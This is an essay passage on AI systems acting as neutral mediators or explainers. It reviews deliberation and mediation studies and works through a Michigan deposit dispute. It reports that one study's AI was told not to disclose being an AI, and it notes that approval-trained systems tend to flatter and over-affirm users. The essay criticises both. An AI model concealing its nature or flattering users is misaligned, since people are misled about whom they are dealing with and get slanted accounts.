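The best-known study of AI as a neutral is by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. They built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. It worked in several steps:

1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
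2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. The members ranked the statements that the system returned, then wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system wrote revised statements in response, and the members ranked those.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. In each group, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator, with some training and the chance of a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. In other groups, agreement rose by about eight percentage points after discussion through the machine, measured by the gap between the shares of members on each side of the question. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

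This is good evidence that the machine can write statements people will endorse, but weaker evidence that it is fairer than a human mediator. Outside raters judged its statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, but found no significant difference in how fairly they summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority view. The human mediators were also not professionals. However, the researchers' analysis of the wording showed that the machine's statements gave minority opinions at least proportionate weight on average. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

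Giving dissenters extra weight is reasonable when a group is discussing the voting age. It would be a mistake if the dissenters were wrong about a fact, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not check facts. Suppose a tenant and a landlord both believe that a late objection forfeits the entire $1,200. The system could write a statement that both endorse, and the tenant would lose $400 that Michigan law probably allows them to recover.

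The researchers trained the machine to win approval, an incentive that can conflict with neutrality. For much the same reason, the Model Standards advise mediators against fees that depend on the result. A company that trained an AI explainer on users' ratings would reward it for explanations that please the person asking.

Hale and Gratch tested newer models on a more ordinary dispute. In their experiment, 164 Americans each played an online seller, and GPT-4o played a customer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. A pair of GPT-5 models mediated some of the disputes, a human with no special training mediated others, and the rest had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most.

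| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal | Openings the mediator used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% | 38% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% | 7% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% | – |

The differences in how many disputes ended without a deal could easily be due to chance. The AI seemed to calm the sellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 just before the AI spoke to 0.18 just after, while the human mediators produced no significant drop. But another language model assigned these scores, and its ratings matched people's only moderately for anger and hardly at all for fear and sadness.

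Hale and Gratch think AI mediators may count as evaluative because they make frequent suggestions. But proposing a partial refund is different from judging whether the seller described the jersey correctly. The study measured emotions, points and deals, so a mediator could have done well in it while misdescribing the dispute.

Other studies suggest that an AI can help people talk without bringing them closer to agreement. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in a divisive political conversation an AI assistant that suggested messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither side's policy positions changed. This assistant's role is closer to an explainer's than the Habermas Machine's is, since the flatmate needs to understand the dispute but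 doesn't have to agree with anyone. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) tested language models in online flame wars and found their abilities "promising yet uneven", with GPT and Claude models ahead of open-source ones.

### An explainer that has heard one party

The tenant's AI has had no input from the landlord. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, studied a similar situation, in which a mediator meets one party alone before the negotiation. They asked 38 students to prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked for about ten minutes to a system built on GPT-4o, which had no information about what the roommates wanted. The other 18 talked to a professional mediator.

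In 36.6% of its messages, the AI affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (up 0.20 points on a five-point scale), while those who had talked to a person rated them as less important (down 0.36). Bergen and Kraus interpret this as a sign that the AI had made its users more entrenched.

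They then told the system to validate less, to ask how a roommate might see things, and to question unrealistic hopes. They also made a second model stricter about which messages it let through. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 16.8%. This shows that developers can reduce affirmation, though the groups were small. Bergen and Kraus didn't report importance ratings for the revised system, so it is unclear whether the students also became more flexible. The students' trust in the mediator rose less than in the first study, and the rise was no longer statistically significant.

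The instructions also told the AI to introduce itself as the student's mediator and not to mention being an AI unless the student asked. Rule 2.4 wouldn't forbid this, but these instructions fit badly with the rule's purpose of making sure people understand whom they are talking to and whose interests that person serves.

The tenant's AI has just written the tenant's demand letter, so it can't meet some of a mediator's duties and has to adapt others.

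**Consent.** A mediator needs both parties to take part voluntarily. The AI can write an explanation without the landlord's agreement, because he isn't bound by it or asked to give anything up. The AI shouldn't call the explanation mediation or imply that he has approved it.

A human who had drafted the letter would have to disclose the conflict of interest and get everyone's agreement before mediating, and might have to withdraw even then. The landlord can't agree to something he knows nothing about, so on a strict reading of the standards the AI should refuse. But if it did, the flatmate would probably see only the letter or hear only the tenant's version, and both are likely to be more slanted than the AI's account. It is better for the AI to write the account and disclose in its first lines that it drafted the letter.

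A lawyer who mediates under Rule 2.4 tells the parties, in effect, "I don't represent you," but the AI has to tell the flatmate that it has been helping one of the parties.

**Impartiality.** After writing the letter, the AI can't avoid appearing partial, but it can still try to write an impartial account. To check this, developers could adapt the test for echoing in advice. They would ask the AI for an account to show a friend, posing once as the tenant and once as the landlord. The two accounts should agree on what happened and on what a court would probably decide.

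**Confidentiality.** The tenant told the AI about the burn mark and the late objection in private. A mediator would need permission to repeat these facts, but the tenant will read the AI's account before deciding whether to show it to anyone, so the AI only has to point out that it includes both. If the tenant asks the AI to remove them, the AI shouldn't describe what remains as a fair account. It could offer a shorter note that doesn't claim to cover both sides, such as "My landlord kept $1,200 of my deposit and I'm disputing it".

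The landlord may have a move-in inventory or a cleaner's invoice, but the AI can't ask him for either. To be fair to him, it should separate what the documents show from what the tenant says, and mention missing evidence that could change its account of the dispute.

Unlike a judge at a one-sided hearing, the flatmate can't make an order against the landlord, but might repeat the story to his other tenants.

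### Facts, values and false balance

An explainer can mislead people by giving two positions equal weight when the evidence clearly favours one, an error called false balance. The risk is greatest for an AI that has learned to sound even-handed about politics and does the same with factual questions, such as the date on an envelope. The deposit dispute contains several kinds of question that need different treatment.

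| Question | What the AI knows | Fair treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tenant object in time? | They took twelve days, and the limit is seven | Say that they didn't |
| Was the worktop burned when the tenant left? | The tenant's photograph shows a burn | Say that it was |
| Did the tenant cause the burn? | Nothing either way | Say that this is unknown, and what evidence could settle it |
| Does ordinary cleaning count as damage? | A Michigan appeals court held that it doesn't | Say so, and mention that the landlord could call this cleaning unusual |
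| Is it fair for a missed deadline to cost someone $800? | The answer depends on people's values | Give the best reasons on each side |

For the factual questions, the AI can use a rule from the American Bar Association's opinion. A mediator may pass on a party's statement, making clear whose it is, but may not make it seem credible when the mediator knows it is false. Suppose the tenant insists that the objection was on time, but the dates show that it was late. The AI should write, "The tenant believes the objection was on time, but they mailed it twelve days after receiving the list." Writing "The tenant says it was on time and the landlord says it was late" might describe the two positions accurately, but it would treat a settled question as open.

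Under OpenAI's default of objectivity, a model gives each side space according to the evidence. That is the right approach to facts, but evidence can't show how much weight someone should give to strict deadlines or to sympathy for people who don't know the law. On a question like that, it is fair to treat both sides with equal care, even if one answer is more popular.

The line between fact and value can be hard to draw. What a court would decide is a question of fact, even for someone who thinks the law is unjust. Whether this cleaning was "ordinary" depends partly on the state of the kitchen and partly on judgment. An AI can also be wrong about which questions the evidence has settled. A confident mistake may do more harm in an account meant to be neutral than in a demand letter, because readers have less reason to doubt it. The AI should therefore name the Michigan rule it relies on so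 that the flatmate can look it up.

### Whether declining to give a verdict is neutral

When a mediator declines to give advice, the parties can still get help, provided they understand the mediator's role and can ask someone else. Under the 2025 opinion, a mediator asked by a party for legal advice should explain that role again and suggest consulting a lawyer. The tenant may have nobody else to ask. If they ask whether to sue and the AI replies that both sides have a point, it is withholding advice, even if the reply sounds neutral.

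The flatmate, unlike the tenant, doesn't have to decide what the tenant should do. But an AI that said nothing about the likely outcome would still leave out the most informative part of the account. Some of the models that Pradhan and colleagues tested rarely reached a verdict on public policy. Withholding a verdict is defensible on a contested policy question, such as whether governments should cancel student debt, but not on a matter of fact, such as whether twelve days is more than seven.

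Silence also favors one side, because the landlord already has the money and is likely to keep it if nobody says what the law probably requires.

If the flatmate asks "So who's right?", the AI can say that the landlord is probably right about the worktop, the tenant is probably right about the cleaning, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the deadline is fair. As in its advice to the tenant, the AI should keep its own preferences to itself unless asked. It should be more restrained if two parties are using it together to reach a deal. It could give both the same prediction, but shouldn't coach either one in private.

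### The account for the flatmate

The account could read as follows, with the duty that shapes each part beside it.

| What the flatmate reads | The duty behind it |
|---|---|
| "I'm an AI, and I also helped the tenant write a letter demanding this money back. I've heard only the tenant's side, and the landlord hasn't seen this account." | Disclosing a conflict of interest; explaining one's role, as under Rule 2.4 |
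| "The tenant paid a deposit of $1,800. The landlord returned $600 and kept $800 for a burned worktop and $400 for cleaning. The tenant thinks all of the $1,200 should come back." | Impartiality: the amounts and each side's position come before any argument |
| "The tenant's own photograph from the day they moved out shows the burn. Michigan gives tenants seven days to object by mail to a landlord's list of damage, and the tenant took twelve. The landlord can probably keep the $800." | Honesty about material facts; avoiding false balance; confidentiality, because the tenant has agreed to share these facts |
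| "That could change if the burn was there before the tenant moved in. I don't know whether it was, and the landlord may have an inventory that shows it." | Quality of process: the account leaves room for evidence from the absent party |
| "The late objection probably doesn't cost the tenant the $400, because a Michigan court has held that ordinary cleaning isn't damage. The landlord could reply that this flat needed much more than ordinary cleaning. I haven't seen a cleaner's bill." | Impartiality: the landlord's best reply appears, although he hasn't had a chance to make it |
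| "If this went to court, I'd expect the tenant to recover about $400." | A prediction, which a mediator may give, without a recommendation |
| "Whether a missed deadline should cost anyone $800 is another matter. Many tenants may never have heard of the rule. On the other hand, a deadline tells both people early on what they still disagree about." | Self-determination: the flatmate can make up their own mind on the question of values |

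The tenant may not like this account, because five of its sentences help the landlord or raise doubts about the tenant's case. The tenant may also want to delete the opening lines, so the AI should explain that the flatmate needs those lines to know who supplied the facts.

The AI can also check its draft by asking what the landlord would object to if he read it. He might dispute how dirty the flat was, but he shouldn't be able to complain that the AI had hidden the burn, the deadline or its own work for the tenant.
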